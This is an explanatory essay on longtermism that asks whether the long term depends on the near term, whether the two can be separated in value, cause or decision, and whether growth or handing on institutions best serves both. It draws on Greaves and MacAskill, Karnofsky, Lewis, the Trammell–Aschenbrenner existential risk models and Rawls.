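# Does the long term depend on the short term, and can near-term and long-term priorities be separated?

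## What the claim says and what it could mean

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more demanding version, strong longtermism, which holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions now. A common reply, the dependence claim, is that good long-term outcomes require people to survive the near term and leave behind functioning institutions, such as farms, courts, schools and laboratories.

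People usually conclude from this claim either that near-term work should come first, or that near-term and long-term work do not compete and nobody has to choose between them.

In the United Nations policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that meeting the needs of people alive today is "a precondition for securing a better future", so the "first action" for future generations must be to keep existing commitments to the living. He also wrote that there is "no trade-off" between present and future needs. These claims are in tension, since people only need to rank priorities when they cannot do everything at once. The brief proposed a UN envoy for future generations, and Global Issues' *Protect future generations from global decisions made today* (2024) raised the question of why such an office should look after 10 billion people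 who are not yet born when so many face hardship now, which assumes that there is a trade-off.

To support his claim that there is "no trade-off", Guterres argued that countries would now be closer to their development goals if they had done more about global warming or pandemic preparedness. This is good evidence that some projects help in both the short and long term, but it doesn't show whether the best projects for one are also the best for the other.

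### Where the argument comes from

The most famous phrase in this area, "In the long run we are all dead", comes from John Maynard Keynes's *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923). As the political theorist Stefan Eich explains in *Are we all dead in the long run?*, Keynes was discussing the quantity theory of money, which in its simple form holds that doubling the amount of cash doubles prices. Keynes granted that this was probably true in the long run. But the theory assumed that people and banks would not change their habits of holding cash when the amount of it changed, and it offered nothing to anyone living through the adjustment. He thought economists had given themselves an easy job if they could only promise that the sea would be flat after the storm.

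So Keynes was attacking one particular long run, the economists' equilibrium. Eich points out that Keynes also speculated in 1930 about life a century ahead, and wrote in 1942 that in the long run "almost anything is possible". An unpublished 1904 essay on Edmund Burke is closer to the present dispute. In it, Keynes argued that people predict remote consequences so poorly that they should seldom give up a present benefit for a doubtful future one. He did not think future generations mattered less. The dependence claim needs a different premise, that the long term depends on the near term, and Keynes's remark about the long run does not supply it.

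The simplest form of the argument, "yours depends on mine", is familiar from competitive school debating. David Cheshier, in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, a column for debaters, describes teams who argue that one issue "captures" another, for example that autonomy is worth nothing once we are dead. Their opponents reply that life without basic rights is not worth living. Cheshier, who directed a university debate programme, thought the blunt version usually failed to persuade, though subtler versions could decide a round. One reason may be that both teams can claim their own issue is the precondition for the other's. A Texas handout, UIL's *Weighing Mechanisms*, lists a related argument called "preclusivity", meaning a harm that arrives before the other side's benefits can.

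### Where the near term ends

Writers draw the line between the near and long term in very different places. Greaves and MacAskill remark that a pundit who takes a "long-term" view means the next five or ten years. They draw their own line at "say, 100 years" from the decision, and philosophers often do the same. In arguments over AI policy, the near term can be the next few years. Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, notes that the average biosecurity project funded by the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund, both longtermist funders, aims to prevent pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years.

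Whether a benefit is near-term or long-term depends on the cut-off date. A malaria net that saves a two-year-old may give her seventy more years. Most of that life is a long-term benefit if the cut-off is ten years away, but all of it is near-term if the cut-off is a hundred years away. The United Nations brief counts more than 10 billion people due to be born before 2100 among future generations, but all of those births fall in the near term as Greaves and MacAskill define it. A longtermist could agree with Guterres about the coming decades and still disagree with him about the next ten thousand years.

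### Three versions of the dependence claim

The strictest version of the claim is about survival. The survival of some people is a precondition of any human future, meaning that there can be no such future without it. An existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another irreversible loss of comparable size, would destroy that future. Jonathan Schell, whose 1982 book on nuclear war Cheshier discusses, used the phrase "second death" for the loss of every possible future generation on top of the present one.

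Survival in this sense requires little of the near term, though. *Homo sapiens* has survived more than 200,000 years of famine, plague and war. Most of the suffering that charities and governments relieve is terrible but does not threaten the species. So the survival version gives a strong reason to work against extinction, which longtermists already favour, but hardly any reason to prioritise other near-term work.

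More often people mean that institutions, knowledge and the natural systems that support them must keep working. Resilience's *earth vs futurism* (2022), an environmentalist attack on longtermism, describes the survival of intact ecosystems as something "without which civilisation will collapse", and objects that longtermist ideas weaken the sense of urgency about climate and ecology. This version of the claim covers much more ordinary near-term work, because hospitals, governments and soils need constant upkeep. The dependence is also less strict, because institutions fail by degrees and societies sometimes rebuild what they lose.

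The United Nations brief shows how easily something helpful can be mistaken for something necessary. Guterres first describes upholding the rights and meeting the needs of people alive today as a precondition of a better future. He later writes that if the present generation fully enjoyed its human rights, humanity would be "much better positioned" to safeguard what comes after. This second claim is about degree and is far more plausible. If a good future strictly required meeting everyone's needs first, the outlook would be bleak, since no generation has ever met them.

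In the remaining version of the claim, present choices set the direction of what follows. Guterres warns that disparities between women and men could entrench a future in which one half of society excludes the other from power. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose decisions about what to study matter mainly for the rest of her life. A long term comes about whichever way such choices go, though it may be a much worse one, so none of them is strictly a precondition for it. This version is as useful to longtermists as to their critics. If present choices shape the future, that may be a reason to look after people now, or a reason to judge those choices by their long-term effects.

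### What a precondition leaves open

A household faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A pension is useless to anyone who dies before retirement, but people can't work out from that fact how much to save.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism*, for example, a venture capitalist sees a certain million dollars as having the same expected return as a 10% chance of ten million. Suppose a woman of forty has a 90% chance of reaching retirement, and £100 saved today will buy £300 of goods when she gets there. The expected value of saving it is £270, so the precondition that she survives to retirement lowers the value by a tenth. The same arithmetic applies to humanity. Greaves and MacAskill observe that even a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the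 expected number.

Whether she should save the £100 depends on the marginal value of spending it on something else, meaning the good done by one more unit of money or effort, given what is already being spent. If she cannot afford to eat, the next £100 should go on food. If she eats well and sees a doctor when she needs to, another £100 of groceries adds almost nothing to her chance of reaching retirement, and the pension is probably the better use. Staying alive is a precondition in both cases, but an extra £100 does much more to keep her alive in the first.

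Her two kinds of spending are also complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. If her chance of reaching retirement rises to 95%, the expected value of the £100 of savings rises from £270 to £285. Likewise, the bigger her pension, the more she gains from living to draw it. But food and pension both come out of one salary. Near-term and long-term work could be related in the same way, each making the other more valuable while both draw on the same money. If so, the only way to decide where the next pound should go is to compare what it would achieve in each.

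### Three senses of "separable"

Someone who says that the near and long term cannot be separated may be talking about value, about causes or about decisions.

The short term and the long term are separable in value if one can add up the good in each on its own and then sum the results. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad writes this as V = S + L, where V is the overall value of an option and S and L are its short-term and long-term value. Greaves and MacAskill also assume separability, which follows almost directly from their working assumption that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. They assume it for convenience and think their argument could do without it. Some moral theories reject separability. If value depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, for example, then whether a future population makes things better depends on how well earlier people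 fared, so long-term value can't be calculated separately.

Separability in causes, by contrast, holds if someone can change one period without changing the other. No one can change the long term without changing the near term, because anything done today for the year 2200 has to work through the years in between. But changing the near term without changing the long term may be quite common. Thorstad argues from what he calls persistence skepticism, the view that most of our actions make no large lasting difference to the long-term future. If he is right, the long term depends on the near term as a whole but hardly at all on most particular things people do in it. Similarly, a person's retirement depends on her having lived through her thirties, but not on what she had for lunch one day when she was thirty-five.

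The value of an action's near-term and long-term effects can be counted separately even when the near-term effects cause the long-term ones. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A child who survives grows up, works and perhaps has children, and some of the effects may come after the hundred-year cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a net programme does 10 units of good before the cut-off and, through the children it saves, 3 units after it. A rival programme, such as a seed vault, does 1 unit before and 8 after. The totals are 13 and 9. The 3 units exist only because of the 10, but they are added in the same way as if they had a separate cause. Thorstad suggests keeping causes and value apart by first tracing an action's consequences forward, then applying a moral theory to them.

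Greaves and MacAskill leave the long-run effects of bed nets out of their estimate. They concede that nets could turn out to be the best way to make the far future go well, though they think this unlikely. A critic who objects that the near term and the long term are causally connected has therefore found a real gap in the estimate. Including the missing effects might change which programme comes out ahead, but it would not show that near-term and long-term effects cannot be counted separately and added together.

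For anyone allocating money, the sense that matters most is separability in decisions, which means that priorities for each period can be set independently. A shared budget prevents this, even where the causes are unrelated, because a pound paid into a pension can't also be spent on mending the roof. Separate budgets restore some independence, as when an employer pays into a pension fund before the employee receives their wages.

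Choosing would also be easier if the same projects were best for both periods. Thorstad's convergence thesis is that what is best for the near term is often close to best for the long term too. His example is the view that promoting economic growth is among the best policies for both. Alexander similarly thinks that longtermism and thoughtful short-termism fairly rarely reach different conclusions in practice. Greaves and MacAskill are more doubtful. They write that if bed nets were best for both periods, it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence", a phrase they borrow from Lewis.

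Strong longtermism includes a one-sided form of separability. Greaves and MacAskill claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. If the first part is true, a decision-maker can start by looking only at far-future effects to find the best options. Those effects must all still come about through near-term events. A strong longtermist can therefore fully accept the dependence claim while denying that it gives near-term benefits any priority.

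## The view that making the near term go well is the best long-term policy

Defenders of near-term work can resist that conclusion by arguing that near-term benefits are the best means to a good future, which is the most ambitious form of the convergence thesis. On this view, someone who cared only about the year 3000 should still pay for schools, clinics and economic growth today.

### How helping people now might help everyone later

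In *The hinge of history*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) considers the idea that people now live in a short and dangerous period that will decide whether their descendants spread through the galaxy. He thinks this could be true. If it is, he argues, relieving poverty and paying for schooling would improve humanity's course about as well as nearly any alternative, and this help will have done good even if the idea is false.

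Much depends on the first of these claims, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people now live at the hinge. If they don't, poverty relief does 10 units of good and a project aimed directly at preventing extinction does 1. If they do, and Singer is right that the two are about equally useful, each does 1,000. Poverty relief then has an expected value of 208 and the direct project about 201. But if poverty relief would do only 100 units of good at the hinge, its expected value drops to 28, far below that of the direct project.

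Singer offers no evidence in his short column that the two are equally useful. He gives a different reason for choosing projects that also help the living, which is that Lenin, Stalin and the Nazis all justified their crimes by appealing to a glorious future. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to sacrifice people for posterity, but a donor can't use it to estimate how far a new school lowers the risk of extinction.

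The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, suggests how the school might do so. Better values, more just societies and wider opportunities may make future people more able and more willing to respond well to a crisis. For example, the officials who would handle a pandemic in 2070 are children now, and some of them are not in school. This is plausible, but it shows only that poverty relief helps the future somewhat.

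*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, makes a broader case. Its writer offers ten arguments, calls them all weak, and claims only that convergence would not be surprising. Some of the arguments point to problems that both sides share. Politicians rarely look beyond the next few years, and the British government's national risk register covers only the next two. Someone worried about care for the elderly in 2050 and someone worried about pandemics in 2250 both need governments that plan better, and the writer reports having built a coalition of such people while working on British policy. The post also mentions catastrophe prevention as a shared aim, and the habit of planning in steps of 10 to 25 years. A critic replied that if governments neglect the next few decades, there are probably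 better near-term projects than the usual ones, but these need not be the best projects for the next few millennia.

The post also argues that perhaps only people who can measure their results soon do much good. Its reasons are that most social programmes probably don't work, although the people running them are usually convinced that they do, and that international development took decades of failure to learn what could be changed. The same critic answered that near-term results don't reveal long-term ones, which may well be larger and could be in the opposite direction. A trial can show that malaria nets prevent deaths within two years, but not how they affect the world in 2300. Feedback is therefore useful for finding out that a programme has failed, since a school that teaches nobody anything won't improve the future by educating people, but it is much less useful for ranking the programmes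 that work by their long-term effects.

A more promising argument is that some ways of doing good are far more powerful than others. If a few are hundreds of times better than the rest, the same one could easily be best for both the near term and the long term. The writer's candidates include economic growth, better science and becoming prime minister.

### Indirect effects

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the mechanism behind much of this in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013). A bed net keeps a child alive and healthy, so she can contribute more to her society, which helps other people contribute more, and so on. If people on average do good when they gain more power over their lives, these indirect effects could be much larger than the direct ones. Karnofsky's evidence was that life has improved by nearly every measure since the Industrial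 Revolution, and that richer societies have often dealt with the problems that wealth created. For example, American sulphur dioxide emissions soared in the mid-twentieth century and then fell a long way.

He concluded that working on any problem might be a way of working on the others, so the best way to improve women's education could conceivably be to buy malaria nets. The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted this in the comments. He wrote that if solving one problem benefits people ten times as much as solving another, one should normally expect its indirect effects to be ten times as large too, so counting them wouldn't change the ranking.

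Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor chooses between two problems. Solving problem X would save 1,000 lives, and the donor has a 10% chance of solving it. Solving problem Y would save a million lives, but the chance is only 0.1%. Counting only direct effects, trying to solve X is worth 100 expected lives and trying to solve Y is worth 1,000. Now suppose that each person saved has a 1% chance of tackling the remaining problem, with the same odds as the donor. Solving X would produce about ten such people, who together would have about a 1% chance of solving Y, which is worth 10,000 expected lives. Karnofsky concluded that X was better by about a factor of ten.

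But he had left out the donor's 10% chance of solving X. Including it makes X worth about 1,100 lives, against 1,000 for Y, so the two are nearly equal. That is still a big change from the direct comparison, where Y was ten times better. Beckstead objected that the example relies on Y being enormous compared with everything else, though he later conceded that it might apply to all-or-nothing successes that change the world. Karnofsky accepted this.

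The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more basic problem, which is that indirect effects, even if good, could be tiny compared with the direct ones. The correlation between health and wealth doesn't show how much a given donation adds to either. Beckstead, however, thought that projects differ less in how much they empower people generally than in how much immediate good they do, so counting indirect effects makes many projects closer in value. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* reaches a similar view. If this is right, a longtermist has less to lose by funding near-term work, but it doesn't follow that near-term work is the best choice.

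In a later essay on the moral value of the far future (2014), Karnofsky argued only that even someone who gives the far future overwhelming value has good reason to consider tangible near-term projects, including GiveWell's top charities.

### Economic growth as the test

If any single policy is best for both the near term and the long term, it is most likely promoting economic growth. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that improving the long-term future is the top moral priority and that maximising sustainable growth is the way to do it. It also cites Hauke Hillebrandt, who argues that growth is the best way to help poor countries develop.

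Compounding makes Cowen's case look very strong. A household income of $10,000 that grows by 2% a year will reach about $72,000 after a century. At 3%, it will reach about $192,000. After two centuries, the faster-growing income will be about seven times as large as the slower one. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) report the argument that faster growth could make people better off at every future time, and that the total gain would be enormous because the Earth might support civilisation for millions of years.

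Ord noted, however, that on the usual view each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare, so exponential growth in income produces only linear growth in welfare. In the example above, the household whose income grows at 3% ends the century with 165% more income than the other, but its gain in welfare is only about 50% larger.

It is also hard to raise growth with aid. Ord called attempts to do so in poor countries the main failure story in the history of aid, while attempts to improve health had succeeded on a huge scale. Karnofsky thought the evidence on growth was inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid, but he still preferred health programmes. So even in the near term, it's far from obvious that a donor should fund growth directly.

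Greaves and Tarsney's main objection is that welfare will probably reach a plateau. Beyond some level of wealth, more money seems to make little difference to how well people live, and only so many people can live on Earth at once. If welfare follows an S-shaped curve, faster growth today gets people to the plateau sooner but doesn't raise it.

Suppose the world produces 50 units of welfare a year now, rises steadily to 100 over three centuries, and then stays there for a million years. Bringing all of this forward by ten years adds about 490 units. That is a huge gain by ordinary standards, worth nearly ten years of the world's current welfare, but it is only 0.0005% of the total, because nobody who lives after the plateau begins is any better off. That whole future is worth about 100 million units, so reducing the chance of losing it by one in 100,000 would be worth about 1,000 units, or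 twice as much as bringing progress forward by ten years.

Greaves and Tarsney allow an exception for space. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so a civilisation that started settling space earlier could end up larger, which would raise the plateau. They suggest this may be the best longtermist argument for growth. But it also gives longtermists a reason to fund rocket engines and Moon bases, which few people who want the near term to go well would put first. Greaves and Tarsney add that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it matters more that humanity settles space at all than that it does so quickly.

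### Whether growth makes humanity safer

Given the plateau, growth may matter for the long term mainly because it affects humanity's chances of survival. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued in *Existential risk and growth* that faster growth would increase the danger at first but improve those chances in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) substantially revised the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

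The argument starts with the hazard rate, the probability per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, R, and the probability that no such catastrophe ever happens is e^(−R). With a hazard of 0.1% a year for a century, R is 0.1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that century is about 90%. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% for ever, R would grow without limit and catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. A long future is therefore possible only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough to keep R finite.

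Now suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that society passes through each level once. If society would spend 50 years at a level where the hazard is 0.2% a year, that level contributes 0.1 to the cumulative risk. Moving through it twice as fast halves the contribution to 0.05. The annual risk may rise sooner, but people face it for fewer years. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make eventual survival less likely, though stopping can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

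None of this explains why technology should ever become safe. The next step therefore brings in a planner who can give up consumption in return for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard becomes

h = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. A higher A or a higher x means more danger. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so that a society which kept its consumption steady and spent all its new wealth on safety would see the hazard fall.

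A poor society has urgent uses for its money and less to lose, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, another 1% of consumption adds less and less to their welfare, while the civilisation they could lose becomes more valuable. At some point the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that income inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. Some economists later found a similar pattern in pollution.

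Whether the hazard falls far enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a year of life. The benefit of another 1% of consumption then shrinks towards nothing and the value of civilisation levels off. The planner accepts less and less risk for the sake of consumption, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or settles above zero, and a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

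Faster growth therefore shortens the time spent at each level of danger, and people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Expecting a better future can also make the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If 100 million units of future welfare are at stake, that increase would be worth 700,000 units, far more than the 490 units above.

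But a ten-year leap means raising the technology of the whole world by 22%, which no donor can do. A single day's progress would add about two in a million to the chance of survival. In practice, a longtermist would need to compare the cost of bringing the world forward by one day with the cost of achieving the same increase by other means, such as better pandemic detection.

### Why the model leaves the question open

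Greaves and Tarsney, discussing the 2020 version, say that Aschenbrenner considered only one factor and that it is unclear whether growth raises or lowers the risk overall. They give the counterexample of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board). If the danger from it depends on the values of the governments and companies that dominate the world when it arrives, and those values are slowly improving, then faster growth would increase the danger by bringing the technology sooner, when those values are worse.

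The revised model does not remove this worry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a case in which safety measures improve at a pace that technology does not affect. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce a positive chance of long-run survival to zero. Greaves and Tarsney's example works in the same way, with moral values in place of safety measures. The effect of faster progress on survival therefore depends largely on whether the things that keep people safe speed up too. Vaccine development probably does, but building treaties and trust between rival governments may not.

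Another weak point is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that policy balances safety against consumption optimally. They acknowledge an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that real policy is far from optimal. But they think slowing technology would make people safer only if the failure of policy were severe and lasting, which it might be. One commenter on the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. In the model, however, wealth makes people cautious because they gain less from consuming more.

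The model also assumes that danger comes mainly from having a technology. If it comes from inventing the technology instead, each invention is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and inventing faster doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can then raise or lower the cumulative risk, depending on whether several inventions at once are more dangerous than the same inventions in sequence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy run by advanced AI in which bursts of growth raise the extinction hazard if nobody mitigates the risk. In that model, when the value of extra consumption falls quickly as consumption rises, the planner accepts very little extinction risk in exchange for faster growth.

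In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth and safety conflict only above that rate, and nobody knows whether the world is above or below it. The research undermines one common argument against growth, since a policy can make the next few decades more dangerous and still reduce overall risk. It doesn't establish that growth is the best long-term policy.

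Even that would not be enough to justify Singer's recommendation. In this model, what matters is growth in the world's most advanced technology and in the wealth available for safety. A primary school in a poor district may add a little to both decades from now, but a research laboratory would probably add more.

### Lewis's objection

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis gives a general reason to expect this kind of gap. He imagines Oliver, who tells Eleanor that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera turns out to be best for that too.

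Lewis accepts that good things tend to go together. People who run fast can usually throw fairly far, and what helps the global poor generally helps the far future. But the fastest runner in a large group is unlikely to be the best thrower, because elite runners train more for running and less for throwing. Even without that trade-off, throwing depends on more than fitness, and one of the many good but not outstanding runners will probably be stronger in those other respects.

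To see the size of the effect, suppose that there are 1,000 possible projects, each with a near-term score and a long-term score. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, about as strong as one could hope for. The best of the 1,000 on the near-term score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its expected long-term score is the correlation times that figure:

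0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6

This is a good score, higher than about 95% of the projects get. But around fifty projects are still better for the long term, and the best of them will typically score 3.2. The chance that the same project ranks first on both lists is roughly one in twenty.

Lewis also suspects bias. People who have just become convinced that the far future is overwhelmingly important often find a new reason to keep supporting the same charity, and he admits that he did this himself with global poverty. He thinks they usually stop reasoning too early, calling direct attempts to help the far future speculative without checking whether the long-term effects of poverty relief are any less so. Singer is open to this suspicion because he argued for relieving poverty long before he wrote about the hinge of history, though Lewis would agree that this doesn't make him wrong.

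One reply is that people may defend a cause because others have asked them to. The head of Giving What We Can, an organisation people associated with fighting poverty, made this point in a comment on the forum version of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. She was very uncertain which cause was best, but event organisers kept asking her to present the case for poverty relief.

The statistical argument also has limits. Lewis himself lists conditions that make one option more likely to be best for both the near term and the long term, such as having few options to choose from. A transport minister choosing between three road schemes could easily find that one is best for both, even if a philanthropist who can fund anything could not. The convergence post similarly suggests that a policy maker may find the two aims converge where a programmer choosing a career would not.

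Very unequal scores also make a double winner more likely. The bell curve in the example has few extreme values, but if a handful of projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, and for the same reason in both periods, they will tend to top both lists. The argument from powerful tools could therefore still be right, but supporting it requires evidence that such tools exist. Growth, the best candidate, has turned out to be hard to assess.

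I think the most persuasive reply on the statistics is that people have to guess the long-term scores, which the example assumed they could see. If their guesses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true scores, the project that looks best will have an expected long-term score of 0.3 × 3.2, or about 1. Picking the near-term winner would give 1.6. Lewis accepts the principle in a footnote, saying that one should use an indirect measure when it tracks the truth better than direct estimates do.

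So the disagreement depends on two correlations that no one has measured. Near-term scores also contain errors. If the measured scores correlate at 0.8 with the true near-term ones, and the errors are unrelated to the long term, the 1.6 falls to about 1.3. Lewis also suggests combining both kinds of information, which would usually do better than relying on either alone.

Someone who cares equally about both periods can look for the project with the highest combined score instead. In the original example, with every score visible, that project would typically score about 2.8 on each list. Splitting the money between the near-term winner and the long-term winner would average only 2.4 on each. This is an argument for work that benefits both periods, but it depends on weighting them equally. A strong longtermist, who thinks the differences between projects are vastly larger in the long term,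 will accept almost any near-term loss to get from 2.8 to 3.2.

Lewis concludes that the best project for one cause is unlikely to be the best for another, but that "it is pretty likely it will be pretty good" for the other. People working on poverty and people working on the far future therefore have good reason to support each other's work, even if they shouldn't expect to agree on how to spend the next pound.

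### Whom to help

Lewis adds that people who value near-term help mainly for its long-term effects should look for the kinds of help where those effects are greatest. In practice, he says, they tend to recommend the same projects as before.

In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, Beckstead argued that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. People in rich countries produce more on average, and their societies innovate more, so saving them probably has larger indirect effects. In the comments on the GiveWell post, he expressed the general idea as a "flow-through ratio", the amount of indirect good per unit of direct good. Karnofsky made a milder version of this argument in his post, writing that helping people who are well placed to contribute to society is particularly valuable, compared with simply relieving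 the suffering of people who are not.

Beckstead's claim is about the value of saving a life, but donors also have to consider the cost. Suppose that saving a life costs $4,000 with malaria nets in a poor country and $400,000 in a rich one (the second figure is invented). Then $400,000 would save 100 lives in the poor country. If each of those brings indirect benefits worth two more lives, the total is 300. To match that, the one life saved in the rich country would need indirect benefits worth 299 lives, about 150 times as many as each life saved in the poor country. Beckstead also thought that the people who contribute most to general empowerment are often the hardest to help. His claim therefore does not show that donors should move their money from poor countries to rich ones.

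The reason for helping can change who gets the help. A donor who buys bed nets because children are dying has no reason to ask how productive those children will be. If the donor's aim is to benefit people in the year 3000, they have to ask, and should be ready to fund a hospital in a rich city or a laboratory instead if that would benefit those people more.

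## The view that each generation should hand on working institutions

One view is that people today owe their successors the capacity to run their own affairs. That means handing on a living population, just and competent institutions, knowledge, and the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Later people would decide for themselves what to do with this inheritance. This aim is more modest than trying to meet the particular needs of people in the year 3000, and it avoids most of the guessing about what those needs will be.

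Ord defended a similar view in a 2024 comment on the forum post *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* Nobody can visit the distant future to find out what would help, as a donor can with a distant country. Ord thought that people today could still allow future people to exist and leave them resources, open options and a civilisation that has not collapsed. He called such resources and options "universal goods" because their owners can exchange them for whatever they turn out to want.

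### Rawls's just savings principle

The American philosopher John Rawls set out the most influential version of this view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His just savings principle concerns how much each generation must save for its successors. He counted knowledge, culture and skills as savings, along with factories and machines, because just institutions depend on all of them.

To work out how much each generation should save, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society or history. They know they are all alive at the same time, but not when, so they can't tell whether their society is rich or poor. They have to agree on a rate of saving for every stage of development. A very high rate would be a disaster if they turned out to be poor farmers, and a very low one would leave them with little if they lived later. He thought they would ask poor generations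 to save little and richer ones to save more.

But these people might see no reason to save, since no agreement can change whether their ancestors saved. In 1971 Rawls addressed this problem by assuming that they care about their descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that he later dropped this assumption and instead required them to choose a principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. This gives them a reason to save, since few people would want their ancestors to have saved nothing.

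Rawls also thought that justice stops requiring net saving once just institutions are secure. Until then, in the accumulation stage, each generation helps to build up whatever those institutions need. In the steady state that follows, each generation should still leave at least the equivalent of what it received, just as a town with a finished waterworks must keep replacing the pipes.

Rawls thought required saving could stop partly because its purpose was to secure just institutions and effective liberty. He thought these did not require great wealth, which might even get in the way. He also objected to the sacrifices that utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total welfare, could demand. Suppose a generation living on 20 units of welfare could give up 5 to raise a later generation from 100 to 110. Total welfare would rise by 5, so a utilitarian would approve. Rawls thought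 it unjust to demand this of poor people for the benefit of much richer ones. He agreed with most longtermists that welfare doesn't matter less because it comes later, but he limited what any generation can claim from its predecessors and treated saving beyond that limit as voluntary.

The principle also gives governments a way to rank the present against the future, which the dependence claim alone does not. Rawls wanted society to make the prospects of its poorest members as good as possible. But he accepted that money spent on the poor today can reduce savings, so he gave saving priority up to the amount that justice requires. If a developing country produces 100 units and ought to save 10, help for the poor must come out of the other 90.

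His principle does not explain why there should be a next generation at all. For most of the discussion he assumed that the number of future people is constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as a sufficiency view, on which the living owe future people enough of something, here the conditions for just institutions. Such a view can forbid parents to have a child whose life would fall below the threshold, but it doesn't require anyone to have children. It may therefore give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to one without people.

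Some philosophers fill this gap with a duty, owed to past and present people, not to wilfully destroy what earlier generations handed down. This duty would rule out starting a nuclear war, but it wouldn't clearly require anyone to pay for asteroid defences. Samuel Scheffler goes further, pointing out that much of what people value now presupposes that others will live after them. A scientist who expected humanity to die out in fifty years might see little point in starting a project that would take sixty.

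### The Brundtland definition

Governments are more likely to know a similar idea from the Brundtland Report, *Our Common Future* (1987). The World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined sustainable development in it as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". This definition is also about capacity, because a government can protect people's ability to meet their needs without predicting exactly what they will want.

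Rawls held that society must set aside the required savings before helping the poor. The World Commission instead gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor, while also requiring governments to protect the future. Its definition includes no way to choose between these aims if a country can't do both. The commission recognised that technology and social organisation limit how far the environment can meet needs, so improving either could ease the conflict.

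The two standards can also require different amounts. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, contrasts an egalitarian view with a reading of sustainability that requires only that future people have enough. Suppose a generation inherits resources worth 100, and its successors will require 60 to meet their needs. The generation may use up 40 on the sufficiency reading, but in Rawls's steady state it must pass on the equivalent of the full 100.

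### Planning one step at a time

There is also a practical argument for handing on capacity. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* claims that detailed plans rarely reach beyond 10 to 25 years, even when planners care about what happens later. Someone concerned about 2300 should therefore work out what the world ought to look like in about 2050, so that people then are well placed to plan for 2075, and so on.

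The writer thinks this view should appeal to people who care only about those now alive. A human life lasts 70 or 80 years, so perhaps two-thirds of what matters to such people is too far off to plan in detail. They too would want to leave the next planners in a strong position.

To support the argument, the writer suggests making the best possible plan for the next trillion years, then planning again while ignoring the last 90% of that time. The two plans will probably be the same. Repeating this with ever shorter periods must eventually change the plan, but the writer doesn't know when, and thinks a hundred-year plan could well match a trillion-year one.

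This is less persuasive for the shorter periods. The first few plans are the same because nobody knows anything useful about what will happen in 100 billion years, but people know some things about the next thousand years. A nuclear waste store that will leak in 300 years makes no difference to a hundred-year plan, but a thousand-year plan should include fixing it.

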